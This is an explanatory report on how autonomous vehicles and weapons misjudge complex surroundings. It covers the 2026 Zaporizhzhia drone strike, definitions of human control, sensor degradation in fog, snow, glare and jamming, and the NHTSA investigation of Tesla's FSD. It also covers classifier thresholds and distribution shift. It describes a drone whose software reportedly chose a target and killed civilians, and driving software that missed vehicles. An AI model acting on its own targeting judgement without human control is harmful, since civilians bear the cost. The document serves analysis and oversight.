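# Autonomous vehicles and weapons in complex surroundings: how they miscalculate and what oversight helps

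## What these systems do and how much a person decides

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings, interprets them and acts without a person choosing each action. Robotaxis, for example, carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People always decide something, even if only where and when to switch the machine on. How much they decide varies widely and can be hard to determine, as a 2026 drone strike in Ukraine shows.

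### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine close to the front line, and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, but its onboard software reportedly chose the exact object to strike once it was near, most likely propane tanks. The drone never reached them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it could not get past an apartment block in its path and blew up against a wall, close to people who had taken shelter there.

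Autonomous vehicles and weapons repeat a decision loop of sensing, identifying, predicting and planning, and acting. Soldiers know a similar loop, the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US colonel John Boyd. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses Boyd's loop to explain where software can help a commander.

The Zaporizhzhia drone sensed its surroundings with a video camera. Its onboard computer identified the drone's location by matching the camera's pictures against stored images of the terrain, and close to the petrol station it searched the pictures for the kinds of objects it had learned to recognise. Prediction matters less for a drone heading for a fixed tank than for a car among pedestrians. The drone planned by turning the tank's position into a flight path that avoided any obstacles in between. It acted by moving its control surfaces and, on impact, setting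 off the charge.

The published accounts do not show where in that sequence the drone failed. The camera may not have detected the building, the software may have miscalculated the clearance, or the aircraft may not have turned or climbed on command.

### How firm the account is

Almost all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Kramer's sources were drone experts, military commanders and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They first became suspicious because the drones carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images and code on it. They said the code showed what the drone would recognise and attack. The officials also said that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals.

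Outside confirmation is limited. Nvidia confirmed that the computer in The Times's photographs was its Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars, but the photographs were of two drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, notes that the article does not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target, according to Outlook India (2026). Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike, according to Meduza. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister described a drone of the same model, the Molniya, with a camera and a computer but no control antenna.

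A missing antenna rules out a pilot on a radio link, but it doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone may also lack an antenna if it follows a fixed route, like an aircraft on autopilot. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian rendering of the Times report, includes this caution and the reply that a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip. But such a drone might need the chip to process images if it steers by landmarks. And in some earlier Russian tests of the V2U, a drone with the same module, the software only homed in on a target that a person had already picked. The claim that software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia therefore depends on the code, which the public knows only through the officials who read it.

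Even if they read it correctly, the label in the headline of Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is open to dispute. People chose the city, the petrol station and the kinds of object that the software would look for. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting software. But according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she writes in her analysis of Russian systems that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Still, no person picked out the tanks, and without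 a radio link no one could call the drone back.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described with three terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop an action in time. These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India notes. They are also limited in practice because each term describes a whole machine, while people may have different roles in its navigation, choice of target and firing.

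Militaries have good reason to automate some functions and not others. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* separates navigation from target recognition, and credits autonomous navigation with making drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. An army can get much of that gain while a pilot still chooses the target. In the earlier AI drones used by both sides in Ukraine, a pilot selected the target and software then flew only the "last mile". According to Ukraine's defence ministry, a newer interceptor drone works similarly, with an operator selecting the incoming aircraft and giving the order to engage, and software doing most of the rest.

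The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, divides the work differently. The crew steers the ship, sets the conditions for firing and switches the gun to automatic mode. The gun's radar and computer then find, track and fire at whatever meets those conditions, unless the crew orders it to stop. Because the crew can intervene, this is nominally a human-on-the-loop system. However, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so a sailor who needs eight seconds to understand the display cannot intervene in time and is effectively out of the loop.

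In a robotaxi, the passenger chooses the destination and very little else. Software picks the route, sorts the objects ahead into cars, cyclists and things it can ignore, and steers and brakes. Operators also employ remote assistance staff, who respond to queries from the software or suggest a path but do not drive the vehicle. A person may therefore help decide what to do when a delivery van blocks the lane, but have no part in the vehicle's response when a child runs into the road half a minute later.

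| Machine | Navigation | Choice of target or obstacle | Firing or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | People set the destination; software steered | People chose the petrol station; software chose the object | Software; no radio link for a person to use |
| Drone with "last mile" guidance | Pilot, until the final approach | Pilot | Pilot commits the drone; software completes the attack |
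| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Software, after the operator's order | Operator | Operator gives the order; software carries it out |
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Crew steers the ship | Software, within conditions that the crew sets | Software, unless the crew stops it |
| Robotaxi | Passenger names the destination; software steers | Software, sometimes with remote assistance | Software |

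### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works on the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons similarly but also describes how they work. Sensors pick up features such as heat, shape or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile.

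Whether the drone used in Zaporizhzhia was autonomous depends on what "target" means. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon whose software chose the aim point. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it and the drone was autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations also counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects targets independently, which excludes even munitions that circle and wait for a good moment to hit something a person has designated.

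Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* illustrates the same weakness with a hypothetical case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation fits the Pentagon's own examples of a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, the commander's original choice covers less and less of what they hit, and responsibility for an unlawful strike becomes harder to assign.

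Analysts also disagree over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how its users operate it. The Altius, a drone sold by the US arms maker Anduril, could plausibly count as autonomous because it can find and track targets by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on every engagement, so Just Security classifies it as a weapon that its users operate semi-autonomously. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 also says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but some analysts call it fully autonomous because a 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator.

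Governments also disagree on how sophisticated a machine must be to count as autonomous. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, considers that standard close to general artificial intelligence. The Pentagon's standard is far lower. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s, arguably meets it.

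Even officers who work under the US policy on autonomous weapons have misread it. In 2021 a colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons said that a human had to be in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He was wrong, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the surroundings.

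In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, and a conference in November gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The agreement required concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, and that the final version lost its references to predictability and reliability. These two properties matter most for whether a weapon does what its users expect.

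### Wrong judgements and difficult surroundings

A breakdown is a fault in a part, such as a cracked lens or a seized motor. A miscalculation is a wrong judgement by a system whose parts are working as built. Replacing a part can fix a breakdown but not a miscalculation, because the same software will make the same judgement again in the same conditions. The Zaporizhzhia drone crash was a breakdown if a control surface jammed, or a miscalculation if the software misjudged whether the drone would fit through the gap beside the apartment block. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, seems to favour the software explanation. In Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, he calls the AI good but not yet perfect and says the Russians are looking for errors to fix.

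Neither term covers the decision to attack a petrol station, which people made. Even a flawless flight would have ended in an explosion among propane tanks at a civilian site.

Physical complexity, meaning how difficult the surroundings are for a machine, has four parts that do not always go together:

- **Clutter** is everything in the scene that the machine must tell apart from what it is looking for, or steer around. In Zaporizhzhia this included the apartment block.
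- **Variability** is how much the scene changes with light, weather, season or damage. It matters to a drone that navigates by stored pictures of a city under bombardment.
- **The number of other actors** counts the people, animals and machines that move for reasons of their own. Moments before the explosion Bubynets and several others had left the shelter of a wall and were running in different directions across a car park.
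- **Deception** is a deliberate attempt to cause an error. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports.

Ranking a robotaxi and a ship's gun on a single scale of complexity would hide what makes each one's task hard. A robotaxi downtown has to deal with a lot of clutter and many other road users, but it seldom faces an enemy. A ship's gun on the open sea has little else around it, but its opponent has every reason to deceive it.

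Designers deal with this partly by limiting where a machine may work. Its operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and situations in which they intend it to function. A robotaxi's domain might be certain mapped districts, up to a certain speed, without snow. A miscalculation inside the domain suggests a defect in the machine or its testing, while much of the fault for one outside it lies with whoever sent the machine there. It is not known whether the Zaporizhzhia drone's domain included a dense residential block.

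### How errors add up along the loop

Difficult surroundings can reduce accuracy at every stage of the loop, and small losses compound. If a machine's four stages each give the right result 98% of the time, and an action succeeds only if all four are right, the chance of success is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 92%. If harder surroundings lower each stage to 90%, the chance of success drops to about 66%, and failures rise from roughly one action in thirteen to one in three.

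The figures are invented, and the multiplication assumes independent errors, meaning that a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often share a cause. Glare that spoils the camera's picture also spoils the identification and plan based on it. In the 90% case, the overall figure would be 90% if the four stages always failed together and 60% if no two ever did. Independence gives a result near the bottom of that range.

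The calculation also covers only one pass through the loop, which in practice repeats. A robotaxi that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame gets another frame a fraction of a second later, often while it still has room to brake. Repetition helps less when the cause of the error persists across frames, and it cannot help once the machine is too close to stop or turn.

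## How weather, clutter and jamming degrade the sensors

Autonomous vehicles and weapons rely mainly on cameras, thermal cameras, lidar, radar and satellite navigation. Each measures something different, so different conditions degrade each one.

### Cameras

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it from each direction. It captures finer detail than the other sensors, and only a camera can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate that from an object's apparent size, the difference between two cameras' pictures, or how the picture changes as the machine moves.

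Sensors capture less detail of a target the farther away it is. In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, published experiments in which observers looked at models of military targets through night-vision equipment. He measured the detail they needed in line pairs (one dark and one light stripe) across the target's narrowest dimension. To succeed half the time, observers needed about one line pair to detect that something was there, four to recognise what kind of thing it was, and a little over six to identify it, for example as one model of tank rather than another. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per line pair, so Johnson's criteria come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

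In a camera 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.016 degrees. A person 0.5 m wide at 300 m fills about 0.095 degrees, or 6 pixels. Under Johnson's thresholds, a human observer could detect something at that distance, but would need to be within about 230 m to recognise it as a person and about 140 m for identification. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the person but covers less of the scene. Software may do better or worse than a human observer, particularly if it can use movement. It also misclassifies objects in sharp, well-lit pictures, which is a separate problem.

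Direct sun can overexpose part of a camera's image, hiding everything in that part. In darkness, a camera must either amplify a weak, noisy signal or use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has conceded that his cars' cameras have trouble with small animals on dark roads, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Dirt and raindrops on the lens also significantly degrade camera performance, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025).

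Fog washes out a picture because each pixel mixes light from the object with light that the fog scatters. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes, models this with the formula I = Jt + A(1 − t). J is the light that would arrive from the object in clear air, A is the glow of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. t equals exp(−ad), where d is the distance to the object and a, the extinction coefficient, rises with the density of the fog. As t approaches zero, the pixel takes on the colour of the fog. Brightening the picture does not help, because it brightens the fog too.

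### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm objects, so it works in complete darkness and clearly shows a pedestrian on a cold, unlit road. But thermal cameras have far fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. A common width is 640 pixels, and with the same 60-degree view, a person 300 m away would be about one pixel wide.

A thermal camera's picture depends on differences in temperature, which can vanish. Around sunrise and sunset, a vehicle and the ground behind it often reach the same temperature, an effect called thermal crossover. On a hot afternoon a road can be as warm as skin, and rain brings most surfaces closer to one temperature. The infrared wavelengths that most of these cameras use pass through smoke and thin haze better than visible light does, but thick fog blocks both. Ordinary glass also blocks these wavelengths, so a car's thermal camera has to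 sit outside the windscreen, where it collects dirt.

### Lidar

Lidar fires short pulses of laser light, usually near-infrared, and times the reflections. A delay of one microsecond means the object is 150 m away. The reflections form a point cloud, a set of measured positions typically accurate to a few centimetres at ranges of up to about 200 m, by day or night. The points are sparse at a distance. If the rows of laser beams are 0.4 degrees apart, two or three rows hit a standing adult 100 m away.

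In fog, the lidar signal that returns from an object is proportional to exp(−2aR)/R², where R is the distance to the object and a is the fog's extinction coefficient, the rate at which it scatters and absorbs light. The exponent contains a 2 because the light crosses the fog twice, and the signal is divided by R² because the reflection spreads out on its way back. Visibility, the distance at which a dark object keeps 2% of its contrast, is about 3.9/a.

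With 200 m visibility, a is 3.9/200, or 0.0195 per metre. For an object at 50 m, 2aR is therefore 1.95, and exp(−1.95) is about 14%. The R² term is the same in clear air, so 14% of the clear-air signal returns. With 50 m visibility, 2aR is 7.8 and about 0.04% returns. A camera fares better because the light from the object crosses the fog only once:

| Visibility | Contrast left in a camera picture of an object at 50 m | Lidar signal left from the same object |
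|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 38% | 14% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% |
| 50 m | 2% | 0.04% |

These percentages depend on the contrast threshold used to define "visibility". *FogDrive* and *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 um visibility lidar* (2017) use 5% instead of 2%, which changes the constant from 3.9 to 3.0. With the 5% threshold, 50 m visibility leaves 0.25% of the lidar signal, about six times as much as with the 2% threshold. A limit such as "no operation below 100 m visibility" is ambiguous unless it states the threshold.

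*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) found in controlled tests that distance, surface reflectivity and fog density together determine how much light returns to the sensor. A dark car that reflects 10% of the light sends back about as much in fog with 200 m visibility as a white car that reflects 80% does in fog with 100 m visibility.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) gives a far harsher rule, that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. It assumes that range is inversely proportional to the extinction coefficient, which it sets at 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, presumably per kilometre. This overstates the loss, because clear air hardly limits a lidar. A sensor with a range of 200 m loses only about 4% of its light to clear air, and its range is limited mainly by the spreading of the reflected light. When the formula includes that spreading,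 fog with a coefficient of 10 per kilometre cuts the range from 200 m to about 86 m, rather than to the 2 m that the rule gives.

Thick fog is still dangerous because objects emerge from it suddenly. In 50 m visibility, the signal reflected from a stopped vehicle becomes almost 200 times stronger as the distance shrinks from 50 m to 25 m. A car at 100 km/h covers those 25 m in 0.9 seconds but needs about 50 m to brake to a stop, even on a dry road.

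The formula also leaves out the laser light that fog reflects straight back, which can be stronger than the reflection from the object. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a car park by blowing artificial fog between a lidar and one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m away. They recorded the whole returning signal in 7,527 frames, whereas a typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest peaks for each laser direction.

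In the hardest condition, the vehicles' reflections had less than 40% of their clear-air strength, and the true reflection was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the laser directions that should have hit an object. In the middle condition, with 40% to 70% of the strength left, the figure was 65.8%. Many of the reflections outside the top three would probably have been strong enough to measure on their own, but the fog produced stronger peaks.

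This sensor is unusually fine, so a car 15 m away spans several thousand of its laser directions, and the sensor may still detect the car after losing two-thirds of the points. A pedestrian at 60 m spans far fewer directions, so the sensor may be more likely to miss them after the same loss.

Rain weakens lidar pulses less than fog containing the same amount of water, because raindrops are larger and fewer. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) calculates that the extinction coefficient, the rate at which a pulse weakens with distance, still rises with the rain rate. A lidar cannot reliably measure distance once the return is too weak compared with the noise. A wet road reflects pulses away from the sensor, and a glass façade can produce a phantom object behind the glass. Airborne dust blocks pulses and adds false points.

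Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on real winter drives in Michigan and Canada, grouping the frames by how many snowflakes the lidar had registered. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Surprisingly, scores tended to rise as the snow got heavier. Deleting the snowflakes from the Michigan data improved scores by 6.72% on average, so the falling snow was doing some harm, but deleting them from the Canadian data made almost no difference.

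The cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more laser points, which outweighed the harm from the snow. Yang and Bos suspect that a coat of snow enlarges a car and scatters light in all directions, whereas bare paint reflects much of it away. They have not yet tested that explanation, and the heavy-snow frames may have contained cars that were easier to detect. An earlier study found losses of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it pooled data from different lidars. For now, a car's distance and the number of laser points on it predict a lidar's performance better than how heavy the snow is.

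### Radar

Car radar transmits radio waves about 4 mm long. It measures distance from the echo's delay and closing speed from its frequency shift. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller than the wavelength and barely affect the signal. *FogDrive* therefore adds no simulated fog to its radar data, on the grounds that it would be an artefact rather than a real failure.

Radar captures little detail. At 100 m, a radar with one-degree angular resolution cannot distinguish two people less than 1.7 m apart. Ordinary processing also discards echoes below a threshold, which leaves very few points per object, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

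In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) trained a network on radar data that kept more of the original signal. They tested it on K-Radar, a large set of recordings from drives in varied weather, where it scored 16.7% better than the dataset's baseline. It also outperformed several lidar methods in bad weather. However, preparing each frame took about 1.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 31 m. The researchers have not yet optimised that step for real-time use.

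Clutter degrades radar more than weather does. Guard rails and tunnel walls reflect radar signals in ways that make the sensor detect objects that aren't there. Bridges, signs and manhole covers return strong echoes, so some manufacturers have programmed their software to ignore stationary objects, at the risk of ignoring a stopped car. At sea, the echo of a low-flying missile mixes with echoes from the waves.

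An enemy can also jam radar by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency. The noise travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance. The radar's echo weakens with the fourth power because the waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back. If an incoming missile carries the jammer, halving its distance from the radar makes the echo 16 times stronger and the noise 4 times stronger. A ship's gun may therefore get a usable track only when the missile is close, which shortens the few seconds the crew has to intervene.

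### Satellite navigation and its substitutes

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites, and under an open sky it is accurate to within a few metres. In a city, tall buildings block some signals and reflect others. A reflected signal that travels an extra 30 m makes the satellite seem 30 m further away, and the calculated position may be on the next street.

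Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because they come from about 20,000 km away and arrive with only roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A one-watt jammer 10 km away, with nothing in between, delivers more than 10,000 times as much power, which is usually enough to stop an ordinary civilian receiver. Spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals, can be worse than jamming because the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks valid, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has no position.

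Without satellite navigation, a drone can track its own movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. Matching camera images against stored images of the terrain, as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did, can correct this drift. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method, but darkness, fog and low cloud do. It also fails over open water or fresh snow, where there is little to match, and in places that have changed since the stored images were taken.

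That drone reportedly relied on the same camera to find its target, so anything that spoiled the picture could have spoiled both tasks.

### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. In the simplest method, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the system then merges the lists. Newer systems usually combine the data earlier, inside a neural network, so that a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points can together produce a detection that neither would support alone. Both methods are meant to let one sensor make up for another's weaknesses, as when radar keeps tracking a car after fog hides it from the camera.

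The benefit of combining sensors depends on their failing at different times. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of obstacles in clear air and 60% in fog, that fog is present 1% of the time, and that their misses are independent in any given weather. Each sensor then misses about 2.6% of obstacles on average. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss rate of 0.07%, but the true rate is 0.4%, six times higher, and nine-tenths of the joint misses happen in fog. The same mistake is possible with any set of sensors that share a weakness. When one cause makes several sensors or machines fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Another example is dust on a cover that protects both a camera and a lidar.

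Adding a sensor can make detection worse in bad weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing lidar-and-radar detectors and tested them on K-Radar, a set of 58 recorded sequences. The camera image is clear in 21 sequences, partly covered in 28, and so covered by snow, rain or fog in the other nine that no objects are visible. The camera improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or lowered the score because the network used smeared parts of the image as evidence.

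Park and colleagues then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the camera image is. During training, it learned this by comparing the image's features with those from the lidar and radar. In use, it gives the least reliable parts about a fifth of their normal weight. Its average precision was up to 7.4 points higher than that of the detectors without a camera. But the test covered only ordinary cars, and giving bad parts of an image less weight does not replace the missing data. In severe weather, lidar and radar may also return only a few points from an object.

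### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Robotaxi services operate mostly in cities with warm, clear weather, as Ikeda and colleagues point out, so they have driven little in fog or snow. Privately owned cars aren't limited to those cities. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver.

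The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating that software since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a safety recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is looking at six more incidents that may be related.

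NHTSA found that in the crashes it has reviewed, the system either did not detect that conditions such as glare and airborne dust had reduced visibility, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. The agency learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system alerted the driver late or not at all. NHTSA says the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it in these crashes.

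A camera facing into glare still delivers a picture, so software can easily mistake a road where glare is hiding a car for an empty one. A system that reacts to every doubtful picture will annoy drivers with false warnings and needless braking, while a less sensitive one will miss cases where the camera really can't see.

Tesla reported the fatal crash in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on a software update the next day. By the company's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

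That request is part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not reveal what the document contains. The agency also quotes Musk's public claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

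The nine crashes show how the system can fail, but not how often it does. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and in July it was still asking how many miles the cars had driven with FSD on. Human drivers crash in fog too, and Ikeda and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 40,000 such accidents a year in the United States. Nobody has published a comparison of FSD and human drivers at the same visibility.

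Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter. Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* after a Tesla hit a patrol car in California on 13 October 2026. The article's timeline lists no step in the visibility investigation after the March upgrade.

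## Telling a target or an obstacle from everything else

Software receives even a clear picture as a grid of numbers. An image classifier turns those numbers into the name of a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. A detector does this for many parts of the picture and draws a box around each object it finds.

### From pixels to scores

A colour picture consists of three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue light. Most classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative totals to zero, and sends the results to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as wheels. Instead of programming these patterns, developers show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and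 an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the labels.

The last layer produces one raw score per class. A formula called softmax converts these scores into shares of 100% by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the scores are 4 for car, 2 for cyclist and 1 for pedestrian, the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%. Engineers usually call the largest share the network's confidence.

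Training rewards a model for giving the right label, no matter what in the picture led to it. If most tanks in the training pictures stand on grass, the model learns to treat grass as evidence of a tank. Researchers call this a shortcut. A test won't reveal it if the tanks in the test pictures also stand on grass.

### Where to set the threshold

A machine acts on a score only when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real targets or obstacles that the machine detects. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of other things that it wrongly flags. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better classifier or a better image.

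The best threshold for acting depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target or obstacle, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Acting does (1 − p)F of harm on average and not acting does pM, so acting is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). If a robotaxi's designers judge that hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 0.1%. If a commander judges that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter escape, the weapon should hold fire unless p exceeds 90%. These ratios are moral judgements, and someone who leaves the software on its default setting is also making one.

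*What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) lists missed detections first among four ways self-driving cars have crashed in San Francisco.

### How clutter multiplies false alarms

How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of objects in a scene that are what the system is looking for. If a classifier has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and 10 of the 20 objects in a scene are targets, it flags on average 9.5 of the targets and 0.5 of the other objects. Of those 10 alarms, 95% are correct.

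If the same 10 targets are among 1,000 objects, the classifier still flags 9.5 targets on average, but it also flags 5% of the 990 other objects, which is 49.5. Of the 59 alarms, 9.5 are correct, or about 16%. The classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate have not changed, so the share of correct alarms fell from nearly all to 16% only because there are more objects that aren't targets.

To get back to 95% correct alarms, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, a hundredth of what it was. A higher threshold can lower it, at the price of more misses. In this table the 95% and 5% from the example are the second row, and the other rows are invented to show the typical pattern:

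| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct alarms, 10 targets among 20 objects | Correct alarms, 10 targets among 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 15% | 87% | 6% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| High | 80% | 1% | 99% | 45% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 83% |

With the very high threshold, most alarms in the cluttered scene are correct, but the system misses half the targets.

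The calculation assumes that the extra objects are as easy to confuse with a target as the original ones. Adding 980 bushes to a search for tanks would usually produce fewer false alarms than adding 980 lorries.

### When the world differs from the training pictures

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide such shifts into two kinds.

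In a covariate shift, the appearance of things changes but what they are does not. For example, a network trained on daytime pictures may fail to recognize a pedestrian at night. For radar, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the example of a higher viewing angle, which shortens a vehicle's shadow in the image.

In a semantic shift, the correct labels change. A new class may appear, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when developers collected the data, or an existing class may change meaning. For example, if an army starts moving ammunition in white vans, a white van looks the same as before but may now be a military target. More varied training pictures can prepare a network for changes in appearance, but they do little about a change in meaning until somebody notices it and supplies new labels.

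War produces both kinds of shift quickly. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that a military system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Conflict makes all four conditions hard to meet, and he concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In an interview for Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, he describes how one error can cause others, as when a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area holds few civilians and soldiers act on the report with no reason to doubt it and no time to check it.

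The same article describes a sales demonstration in October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company claimed that an algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for an error like that once somebody has seen it. They would not know to watch for an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people if that error had never come up in testing.

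It is easy to foresee that clutter, new viewing angles and camouflage will cause errors in autonomous systems, but much harder to foresee which object will cause one, and when. Holland Michel told UNIDIR (2021) that the failure modes of these systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but "unforeseeable" is too strong for some of them.

### Measurements from radar and drones

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for finding military vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that software must first locate possible targets in the picture and then classify them.

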